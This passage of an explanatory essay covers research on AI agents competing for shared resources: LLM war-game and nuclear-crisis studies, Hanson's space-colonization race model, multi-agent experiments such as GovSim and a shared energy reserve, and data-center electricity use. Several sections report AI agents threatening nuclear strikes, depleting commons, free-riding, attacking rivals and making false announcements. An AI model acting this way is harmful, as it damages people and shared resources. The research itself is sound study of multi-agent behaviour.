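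In the crisis scenarios, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and chose to use them in less than 2 percent. These percentages count single answers, so they can't be compared directly with the results of Payne's simulation, where models look far less restrained. Small risks add up when AI systems face the same decision repeatedly, and Payne's games averaged 16 turns with two decisions each. If each decision had just a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, nearly half of such games would include at least one.

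The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices for some models, by up to 8 percentage points.

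As the differences between countries highlight, all these experiments are limited by the fact that the models were playing states. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model that behaved recklessly in that role may just have played it well. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is good evidence that models differ, but it doesn't show what any of them would do to protect itself. The experiments are more informative about AI systems that advise governments, since an adviser also has to reason on behalf of a state.

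A closer test of the security dilemma would give two AI systems something of their own to lose, make mutual restraint the best outcome for both, and vary how much each knows about the other. The closest evidence so far comes from Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, which includes scenarios about acquiring and limiting weapons. When asked whether countries should pursue nuclear weapons, every model advised against it in at least 99 percent of answers. The models were less willing to join agreements that limit weapons. GLM declined in 72 percent of answers and Gemini in 69 percent, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often than not.

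Some refusals may have occurred because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. In a small follow-up, the researchers repeated three of the arms control questions and let the models propose an alternative. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time offering to cooperate on certain conditions.

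## The argument that a race for space would burn its resources

Nobody owns the stars, and a government could not easily enforce a claim to one a thousand light-years away, because its orders would take at least a thousand years to arrive. Rival settlers would therefore have open access to the resources of space. They would also race one another, since whoever reached a star first could keep it, and selection would favor the settlers who spread fastest. Robin Hanson combined these mechanisms in a model of space colonization. Some readers have concluded from it that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the resources the settlers were competing for.

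### Why only one seed survives

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes settlers who send out seeds, probes that can build a colony from local material. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star and whatever orbits it. The colony grows there for a while and then launches its own seeds.

The model assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. It also assumes that colonists want different things, or that their values change over time, and that each colony acts on its own. Finally, it assumes that the process lasts for many generations, long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

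Suppose a colony at the front can build 1,000 seeds, and one in 100 survives the trip. The colony then founds ten others, and its lineage multiplies. But another lineage could pull ahead by giving up some of this growth for speed. It could launch earlier, with only 500 seeds built, or fly farther between stops and lose more seeds on the way. Some lineage can keep doing this as long as more than one seed per colony survives on average. At a stable front, each colony therefore produces only one surviving seed on average, so a colony that launches 500 seeds can expect 499 to fail.

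If each colony launches N seeds and must launch A for one to arrive, it founds N/A new colonies. The wave's speed is the distance between stops divided by the time from one landing to the next. The front moves at the highest speed at which N/A is at least 1.

Frontier colonies would also put a lot of resources into making their seeds tougher. If the danger per light-year is constant, making a seed twice as resistant can raise its chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. A colony would then be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

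Colonists who fall behind keep trying to catch up, so they have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit. Hanson compares the wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

### What the fire leaves behind

The wildfire comparison suggests a smaller loss than the paper's title does. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In the model, a colonization wave could have passed through our region long ago and left large amounts of starlight and matter unused, which slower colonists might later use. Hanson thinks the most serious gap in the analysis may be that it leaves out these later waves.

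The paper never estimates what fraction of resources the race would destroy. It could be most of them or less than a millionth. The Sun turns about 4 million tonnes of its mass into light every second. In 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross our galaxy, it loses less than a hundred-millionth of its mass this way. So racers could use up all the starlight they caught along the way and still destroy very little of the available resources, unless they also had a fast way to turn the stars themselves into energy.

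In a later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that a similar set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. A strong central government could prevent the race, but only if it acted early. Once enough different colonists were moving away fast enough, nobody behind them could threaten or reward them effectively.

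The chapter also assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage, so colonists have to stop often and selection acts over many generations. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that long-range probes would need far fewer stops, which might lead to different strategies. If probes could reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, selection would have few generations to produce colonists who cared only about speed.

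Fast colonists would still have a large advantage. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) finds that they tend to dominate the universe even if they appear much less often than slow ones. In the same time, a wave moving at 90 percent of the speed of light fills almost six times the volume of one moving at 50 percent. But as Sandberg notes, Olson's model doesn't explicitly include the energy needed to send probes. Its civilizations convert matter into waste heat only after they arrive, so the result is evidence that faster colonists win but doesn't show that they would use a lot of energy to do so.

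### Racing first and spending later

Colonists can care about something other than speed and still race. For example, a civilization that wants to create happy lives might start expanding at the same time as one that wants only to spread, whose members are often called locusts. The first civilization can do everything the locusts do until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start using its resources to create happy lives.

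Its probes would have to carry a record of those values. But they would already carry a vast amount of technical and astronomical data, so the extra information would slow them by perhaps a trillionth. That would delay their arrival by about four days on a journey of 10 billion light-years. Collisions and uneven distances between stars would affect their arrival time far more.

Because the universe is expanding, sufficiently distant galaxies are moving away too fast for any probe to reach them. Sandberg puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years in today's distances. Without such a limit, even a handicap of a trillionth would eventually be decisive. Error-checked copying would also keep the probes' values from drifting much.

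Hanson accepts that this strategy can preserve resources for colonists who control a large part of the initial frontier. They would have to compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the front to matter. He objects that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. However, engineers may find it easier to design a patient probe than to find a patient person.

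Hanson's later chapter is also less pessimistic about the area behind the front. Colonists can devote a tiny fraction of their resources to staying put and still remain competitive for a long time, because selection works only weakly against this. Even if they stayed at just a few oases, Hanson expects that their descendants could resettle nearly all the others. He assumes that defending an oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it, so those who stayed could keep what they had.

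Colonists who race first preserve their values, but they still burn the same resources their rivals would along the way. They would have a reason to stop sooner, though, because extra speed would gain them less as unclaimed galaxies became scarce. They could then keep the last oases they reached instead of burning them.

Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) describes a case in which copying the locusts would require a much greater sacrifice. The locusts burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Other colonists could do the same, but they would lose the galaxy they wanted to use. They would prefer a slower race, and so would rivals who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose. The locusts would have no reason to agree to one, because they want to burn resources as fast as possible. Whether burning a galaxy would gain anyone much speed depends on physics,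 which Carlsmith leaves to others.

### A contest for an unclaimed galaxy

AI safety researchers call it strategy stealing when someone with different goals copies a rival's methods. Wei Dai, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, argues that even rivals who want to keep their resources could burn a large part of them. In his example, two players each own half a galaxy and can burn any part of it to compete for an unclaimed one. Each player's share of the unclaimed galaxy equals its share of everything the two burn. If one burns a and the other burns b, the first ends up with

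0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

This is Tullock's raffle with a galaxy as the prize. In equilibrium, each player burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy equally, and each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it without competing, each would have finished with one galaxy, so the contest destroys a quarter of their combined resources, including the prize.

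More players would waste more. If ten players each started with a tenth of a galaxy, together they would burn 0.9 galaxies, or 45 percent of the total.

But a larger prize can reduce the proportion lost. If Wei Dai's two players competed for ten unclaimed galaxies, they would burn everything they owned, but that is one galaxy out of eleven, or 9 percent. The proportion is highest, at one third, when the prize is twice the players' combined starting resources. Rivals who start with a single solar system and launch directly at the whole galaxy can't waste much of the total, because they own almost none of it.

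The loss grows if winners keep burning what they win to compete for more. Suppose the players start with one unit and repeatedly burn everything they have for a prize twice as large. After ten rounds they have burned 1,023 units and have 1,024 left, so they have lost about half of everything they acquired. If each prize is 100 times what they burned for it, they lose about 1 percent. A race that proceeds in many small steps, like the one in Hanson's model, could therefore waste far more than one in which probes cross the galaxy in a few long hops.

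Wei Dai's example also assumes that burning more always helps a lot. Each player's share is proportional to the amount it burns, so a player that burns two grams against a rival's one gets two thirds of the galaxy. Suppose instead that the share is proportional to that amount raised to the power 0.01. Doubling the amount then raises a player's share from 50 percent to 50.2 percent. Each player burns only a four-hundredth of a galaxy, and the two lose 0.25 percent of the total. The amount wasted depends mostly on how much burning extra resources increases a player's share.

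### What extra speed costs

The energy needed to launch a probe of mass m is

(γ − 1)mc²,

where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) for a probe moving at speed v. The quantity mc² is the energy that the probe's entire mass would release if someone could convert it perfectly.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch energy, in units of mc² | Years behind light after 1,000 light-years |
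|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 0.1 |

Accelerating a probe to 0.999 of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 0.99, and makes it only 0.9 percent faster. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, one participant objected that adding more nines soon stops giving a meaningful advantage. Colonists also need time to turn matter into energy, and the front may be far away by the time those in the middle have harvested much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that a very small fraction of resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, but added that he hadn't looked into it seriously.

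Even with diminishing returns, if the first to land gets the whole oasis, a tiny advantage could be worth a lot, as in an all-pay auction. Arriving a day before a rival would be as good as arriving a century before. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years at close to light speed, a group should be willing to wait a year before leaving if that lets it travel faster by one billionth of the speed of light.

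Physical limits would eventually stop the race for speed. To a very fast probe, the thin gas between stars acts like a beam of radiation. Sandberg estimates that this gas would heat a cube one meter across to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed. A long, thin probe could go faster, and thick shields might help, but dust and radiation would still set some limit.

Reaching high speeds would also take few resources compared with what colonists stood to gain. If they could convert matter into energy perfectly, a single solar system would be enough to send about 50 quadrillion tonnes of probes to each of 10 billion stars at 96 percent of light speed. Less efficient engines would need far more fuel, because a probe may have to carry fuel for slowing down. At 87 percent of light speed, an ideal rocket would have to weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload, and a fusion rocket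 about 64,000 times as much. Even so, a fusion rocket with a 30-gram payload would weigh only about two tonnes.

A group that burns its resources too early can even lose the race. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends probes to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A group with the other 20 percent would need 361 years if it launched immediately, but it can get there in 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming those stars itself.

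Sandberg concludes that powering a very fast expansion would take only a tiny part of the resources it makes available. A participant in the debate over Wei Dai's example, who had once thought Hanson was probably right, came to a similar view after looking into the question. That participant now gives about a 30 percent chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources, and thinks neither side has a strong argument yet.

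### Sending more probes instead of faster ones

Rivals who can't go any faster can still send more probes. Wei Dai suggests that they would spend extra resources on colony ships and warships to escort them, and Sandberg also allows for this. When both sides have reached the speed limit, luck decides who lands first, so each additional probe improves a side's chances. Unlike speed, the number of probes has no obvious limit, so sending more could use up any amount of resources.

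How much rivals would burn this way depends on how quickly they could turn a newly settled star into more probes. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so colonists who could only collect its light would have little energy to use during the race. If they could convert its matter directly into energy, perhaps with small black holes as Wei Dai suggests, each new colony could soon compete for neighboring stars. The race would then be more like the one in which players repeatedly burn everything for a prize twice as large.

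War could add to the waste. Hanson's later chapter and Sandberg's analysis both assume that nobody can profitably take a settled system. Hanson argues that an invasion would use up more resources than it gained, and Sandberg adds that the defenders could destroy the resources first. If that assumption is wrong, the contest would continue after the first landing, and the owners would have to keep arming for as long as anyone could reach them. Large structures built to collect a star's light might be especially hard to defend because they couldn't dodge an attack.

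Fear of losing resources could also make their owners use them too soon. Computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is still cooling, so a civilization that waited could eventually do far more computing with the same matter. Sandberg cites an argument that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. If so, early use could account for nearly all the loss from a race for space.

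## How AI agents treat shared resources in experiments

Researchers have given groups of AI agents small shared resources, such as a simulated lake or power reserve, and recorded how long the resources lasted. In early experiments, the agents usually exhausted them. Later experiments have tested what determines whether a resource lasts, and in some of them agents gave up more to protect a common good than it was worth.

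### Apples and fish

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve agents to pick apples on a grid. The agents learned by reinforcement, trying actions at random and gradually repeating whatever earned them the most apples. Apples grew back faster where more of them were left, and a patch with none left stayed bare until the next game. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps.

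For about 900 games the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good enough to strip the grid, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Better boats likewise reduce the catch in an overused fishery. After about 1,500 games the harvest recovered, mostly because the agents had learned to shoot each other, which left fewer of them picking at any one time.

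An agent that had the apples to itself learned to harvest them sustainably. When the researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, that agent drove the others out of a small territory, harvested sustainably there, and gathered more apples than the others did.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they secretly choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each has 120 tons after a year. If each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month. Another version uses a pasture, and a third uses a river that factories pollute.

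Of the 13 models in the main comparison, eight never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. Several used up everything in the first month, which left each agent with 20 tons instead of 120. The most successful model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going all year in 53 percent of runs. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* later reproduced most of these results, including the advantage of larger models.

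Emptying the lake in the first month is a bad plan even for a selfish agent, so greed alone doesn't explain these failures. Piatti and colleagues think most of the models couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. The resource lasted significantly longer when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

### A power reserve shared by four copies

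*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that don't converse and varies how scarce the shared resource is. Four copies of one model each manage electricity for a user who has surplus power during the day, as with solar panels, and needs power at night. Each user needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and can cover 7.25 from its own surplus. For the other 2.75, the agent can draw on a shared reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or buy expensive power from the grid.

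The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and grows like the fish stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model, fastest when it is half full. It starts half full, and heavy use reduces how much it can hold later. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasted. They also explained that draining the reserve would lower its future capacity for everyone, but never asked agents to cooperate or protect it. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that a run would last 24 rounds.

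Together the four users need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The researchers kept this demand fixed and varied how fast the reserve renewed. If it can renew at most 13.75 kWh a day, the ratio of demand to peak renewal is 0.8. At 9.17 kWh a day the ratio is 1.2, and the reserve can't meet the whole demand for long.

They measured damage by the reserve gap, the average fraction by which the reserve ended each night below the level where it renews fastest. A gap of 0.4 means the reserve was 40 percent below that level on average. The table gives each model's average over ten runs and the calculated results for ideal self-interested users.

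| Demand divided by peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested users, discount factor 0.90 | Self-interested users, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew as much as they needed and ran it down when it couldn't. At a ratio of 1.2, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal, ranging from 1.04 for GPT to 1.48 for Gemini. The reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

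At a ratio of 1.2 the reserve falls short by 1.83 kWh a night. The agents could have prevented this if each had switched off about 0.5 kWh of the 3 kWh it could do without. Once the reserve is empty, it no longer renews itself, and each agent has to get 2.75 kWh elsewhere every night. Over the run, the agents bought grid power equal to between 6 and 15 percent of what they needed from the reserve, and also switched off some demand. Nearly all the purchases came in the second half, so the loss would have kept growing in a longer run.

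### Self-interest would have saved the reserve

The researchers calculated how the same reserve would have been managed by a social planner, and by four ideal users who each cared only about their own service. With a discount factor of 0.95, both the planner and the self-interested users would have kept the reserve at or above its most productive level in all four conditions.

Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain why the agents depleted the reserve. Self-interested users do drain it if they care less about the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, service 14 rounds from now counts about half as much as service tonight, but with 0.90 it counts less than a quarter as much. The models' reserve gaps match those of self-interested users with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that the groups behaved like impatient optimizers.

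In the Great Fish War, by contrast, ten users overfished even when next year mattered as much to them as this one. The results probably differ because a fisher can always use a bigger catch, whereas nobody in the energy experiment can take more than they need that night, so users gain little by grabbing as much as they can.

The researchers acknowledge that impatience may not explain the agents' behavior. In another test, they raised both the reserve's renewal rate and the demand on it, keeping the ratio at 1.2. Self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of 0.19, but the agents' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72. A fixed level of impatience should have explained the results of both tests.

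In each round, the agents also saw only the current reserve and its expected renewal, with no record of earlier rounds. To notice overuse, an agent had to guess how much the others would take and compare the group's total with the renewal. A person with no memory of earlier rounds might drain the reserve too. The calculation is also limited because its ideal users follow one fixed policy forever and the search found only an approximate equilibrium. Other equilibria may exist in which even patient users drain the reserve.

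### When users copy whoever earns more

The same four copies shared the reserve throughout each run. In practice, people can switch to an AI system that gets them better results, which exposes the systems to selection. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested where this selection could lead.

Researchers asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. Half the requests used words such as "altruistic" or "collective", and half used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The 9,216 resulting programs could play in large groups without further work by the models.

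All three games last 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they can't tell who didn't. In the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it. The contributions double and everyone shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, the group gets a benefit only if at least half its members contribute. In the common-pool game, each player takes either half or all of its equal share of a stock. If everyone takes half, the stock grows back completely, but if everyone takes a full share in the first round, nothing is left for the remaining 19 rounds.

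The researchers first mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Results generally worsened as the share of selfish programs grew, but the models differed a lot. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs still cooperated enough for a fairly good result, while groups with a majority of selfish GPT programs did almost as badly as possible. Gemini did worse in the common-pool game, where its programs managed the stock well in any group of four, but in groups of 64 even the collective ones achieved only half of what was possible.

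The next simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After playing several games, each user met another at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50 percent if both had done equally well, and at most 73 percent if the other had done much better. The researchers ran this for 2,000 generations with groups of 4 and groups of 64. The table shows total welfare on a scale from 0 percent, the worst possible, to 100 percent, the best possible.

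| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In a larger group, a player gets back less of what it contributes. A player that gives one unit to the public good gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups also let cooperation spread by luck. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of collective users, and they do so well that others copy them. Only about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64 would consist entirely of collective users.

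The results from Willis and colleagues are the most direct support so far for Hendrycks's argument that selection would favor selfish AI systems. But the selfish programs existed only because the researchers had asked for them. The simulated users also cared only about their own payoffs and could not exclude or punish anyone. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of where selection pressure leads, and do not predict how fast real users would reach that outcome.

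### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Language models sometimes cooperate too much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left, but if it falls short, they may lose it all in a catastrophe.

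When six copies of a model play together, the best plan depends on the risk of catastrophe. If everyone contributes 20, the pool reaches its target and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes and the risk is 10 percent, each player can expect to keep 36. Contributing is better for the group only if the risk is above 50 percent.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player whether the risk was 10 percent or 100 percent. Four of the models also contributed when there was no risk, which gained them nothing. Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the pool had reached its target, and its players ended with an expected 5 units each, whereas the best plan would have left them with an average of 25.5 across the risk levels. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target half the time when the risk was 90 percent and never when it was 10 percent.

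When the researchers asked which plan had the higher payoff at a given risk, three of the models usually answered correctly, but they still contributed about the same amount at low and high risk. Changing the instructions had more effect. When the researchers stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contribution at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 19.9 to 1.4. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

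This kind of cooperation also often fails when different models play together. When all the players were copies of Gemini, each contributed exactly 20 and the group reached the target of 120 every time. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Five Gemini players and one such Qwen player together contribute 118, and these mixed groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

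Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. In a population of six, all playing one game together, Qwen spread most because it contributed less than the other players. At 90 percent risk, groups formed this way would reach the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if the models were equally common. In a population of 30 that mixed randomly into groups of six, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk.

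A larger population helped here, while larger groups did harm in the work of Willis and colleagues. The two results are compatible. An agent that competes only within its group can get ahead by hurting the group, as long as it hurts the others more. If it also competes with agents in other groups, its own group's failure sets it back. Many small groups whose results users can compare seem to favor restraint. The atmosphere and the ocean have no such separate groups, because everybody uses the same one.

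### Rules, talk and better reasoning

Communication reduced overuse by 21 percent in GovSim. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried a less demanding method than open discussion. After each round, every agent proposes a rule for the group, such as a limit on fishing, and the agents vote on which to adopt. They can also give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and see how well some of the others are doing.

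Each run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about how others were doing, about 18 with only the information, and 27 with only voting. Groups that started with selfish attitudes lasted 38 rounds with voting alone. Seeing who is doing best can make things worse in these groups, because the agent with the most fish in a given round is often the one that overfished.

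Gupta and colleagues tested the removal of punishment only on simple programs that followed fixed rules. The programs' restraint collapsed, but language models might react differently. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study, tested language models in public goods games with punishment. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models built for reasoning avoided giving up some of their own payoff to punish others and more often benefited from other agents' contributions without contributing themselves, which lowered everyone's payoff, including their own.

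*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) combined a shared resource with an arms race. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini built industry and weapons, both of which could use up a common biosphere, and attacked each other to seize industry. The researchers also misled them by claiming that green energy would restore the biosphere. When agents couldn't see what their neighbors had, the biosphere was gone by the end of 39 of 48 runs. When they could see this, attacks nearly tripled, but the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5 to 22.6 percent.

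Letting agents announce their next attack, truthfully or not, reduced the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40 to 7 percent. But the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 percent. As with the apple pickers, fighting may have protected the resource by removing some of its users. Bhandary and colleagues ran the first set of tests only once for each combination of settings, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Agents preserved more of the biosphere when they could also see how honest their neighbors had been, even though they fought about as much.

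A single bad member can undo a group's restraint. In *Social Priors* (2026), groups of five copies of an ordinary model sustained GovSim's lake for 12 months in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one of the five copies with a version given antisocial training, none of the 15 groups lasted the year, and they survived less than four months on average. Piatti and colleagues had found a milder effect when they added a greedy newcomer to a cooperative group of four. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, and in some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less. Hardin's claim that one selfish user can end everyone's restraint looks roughly right for groups that can talk but can't expel anyone.

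Agents can sometimes cooperate without talking if each reasons that the others are in the same position. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents are each prompted to consider who else is fishing and whether the others want the same fish. All five then take exactly 10 tons. This works most easily among identical copies, which are likely to reach the same conclusion. Agents with different designs or different needs would have to guess what the others consider a fair share.

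Larger models tend to do better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested a version of GovSim in which agents can change their own rules. In one of its games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 10.8 rounds on average and the smaller Haiku 4.5 lasted 7.8. Qwen 3.5's 122B version lasted 9.8 rounds and its Flash version 2.8. But Mistral Large 3 lasted slightly less time than Mistral Small 4. The uncertainty in these averages ranges from about one round to more than three.

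More reasoning by the same model helps less reliably. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the energy experiment with the models using more reasoning effort, Gemini's reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, Grok's stayed the same, and GPT's rose slightly, possibly by chance. Better reasoning lets an agent see that the reserve will run out, but it can also help the agent see that others might save the reserve.

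### From simulated lakes to real ones

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. The energy, strategy-writing and collective-risk experiments relied mainly on small or cheap versions. Huynh and colleagues had a good reason for choosing theirs, since companies might deploy such models in large numbers, but the results are weak evidence about much more capable models. GovSim's results suggest that stronger models would preserve more of a shared resource, while the free-riding of reasoning models suggests that they might not.

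The agents' goals came from their instructions, and small changes in wording had large effects. Without a stated goal, most models in the collective-risk game paid their share even when it was pointless. When they were told to care only about their own payoff, several stopped paying in games with no risk. Companies will usually tell the agents they deploy to serve the company, so agents in experiments that leave the goal open are probably more generous than deployed agents would be. Agents told to be selfish may be less generous than deployed agents.

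Models may also recognize the puzzle, because their training text includes many accounts of the tragedy of the commons. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly because models might otherwise repeat strategies from their training. A model that holds back when the prompt describes five fishers and a lake may not recognize the same problem when thousands of programs share a database.

The experiments also leave out much of what protects real resources. The energy reserve has no owner, no price and no meter that others can read, though a real one would usually have all three. An owner who charged for each kilowatt-hour would give agents a reason to use less, whatever their discount factor. The results apply best to resources that nobody manages, including new ones that agents start using before anyone can write rules for them.

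In nearly all of these games, the agents that exhaust the resource suffer from its loss themselves. The experiments therefore don't measure how agents would treat a resource that people need but the agents don't, such as a river or a power supply.

Most of the language models were not trained further on the games they played. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to make agents better at getting results, and Perolat and colleagues trained their apple pickers the same way. Those agents were harmless at first, then became skilled enough to strip the grid of apples, and did better again only by driving each other off it. It is still an open question whether language models would follow the same path if their training rewarded them for outdoing rivals over a shared resource.

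## Whether AI competition is depleting shared resources today

Outside experiments, the rivals that use up resources for AI are mostly companies and governments, not AI systems with goals of their own. Companies decide how many data centers (buildings full of computers that train and run AI models) to build and where to get power for them. A company's crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, visits the sites the company sends it to. These companies and governments face the same incentives as fishing fleets and lobbyists. Taxes, contracts and permits can restrain them, but might not restrain an AI system that nobody controlled.

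Competition also accounts for only part of the resources AI uses. A single developer would still need electricity to answer its customers' questions. Rivalry adds the electricity used to train models that duplicate each other and the extra resources used by building in a hurry. It may also lower prices and so increase AI use. Totals for electricity and emissions don't show how much of each is due to competition.

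### When a higher price is only a transfer

Suppose a town uses 100 units of electricity at $5 each, and a new data center's demand raises the price to $7. If the residents use the same amount, they pay $200 more and power plant owners receive $200 more. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a harm that reaches people only through prices. It can hurt poor households badly, but it doesn't deplete a shared resource, and the higher price gives investors a reason to build more plants.

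Depletion is different because no price rises to slow it. If nobody charges power plants for the carbon dioxide they release, the data center's owner has no reason to care how much they release. Contest waste is different again. If two AI companies each pay extra to open a data center a month before the other, and both open on the same day, neither has gained a lead from the extra spending.

### Electricity and household bills

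Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7 percent of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its November outlook projects about 1,000, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). The projection comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

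AI's electricity demand is growing even though AI is becoming much more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and people are doing more of both. Bitcoin miners' efficiency gains also did not reduce their electricity use, but their extra computing produced no more coins, whereas AI users get videos and finished tasks.

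More demand for electricity can raise or lower household bills. Suppose a grid's plants and lines cost $100 million a year however much electricity people use, and fuel costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If customers use a billion kilowatt-hours a year, they pay an average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center uses another 250 million, the average falls to 11 cents, because the fixed costs are spread over more electricity. Even if the grid has to run less efficient plants and fuel rises to 4 cents, the average is 12 cents, still below the original 13. But if the grid also needs new plants and lines that cost another $50 million a year, the average rises to 16 cents.

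Until recently, data centers seem to have made electricity cheaper in most of the United States. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that they lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. Rates still rose, but by less than they would have without data centers.

A simple comparison of states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of the highways that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. Highway length helps predict where companies built data centers, and the researchers argue that it affects electricity rates only through data centers once they account for population and economic output. The estimate fails if that assumption is wrong. Highway length is also a fairly weak predictor,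 so the 6 percent estimate is uncertain, although a test designed for weak predictors clearly rejects an average increase.

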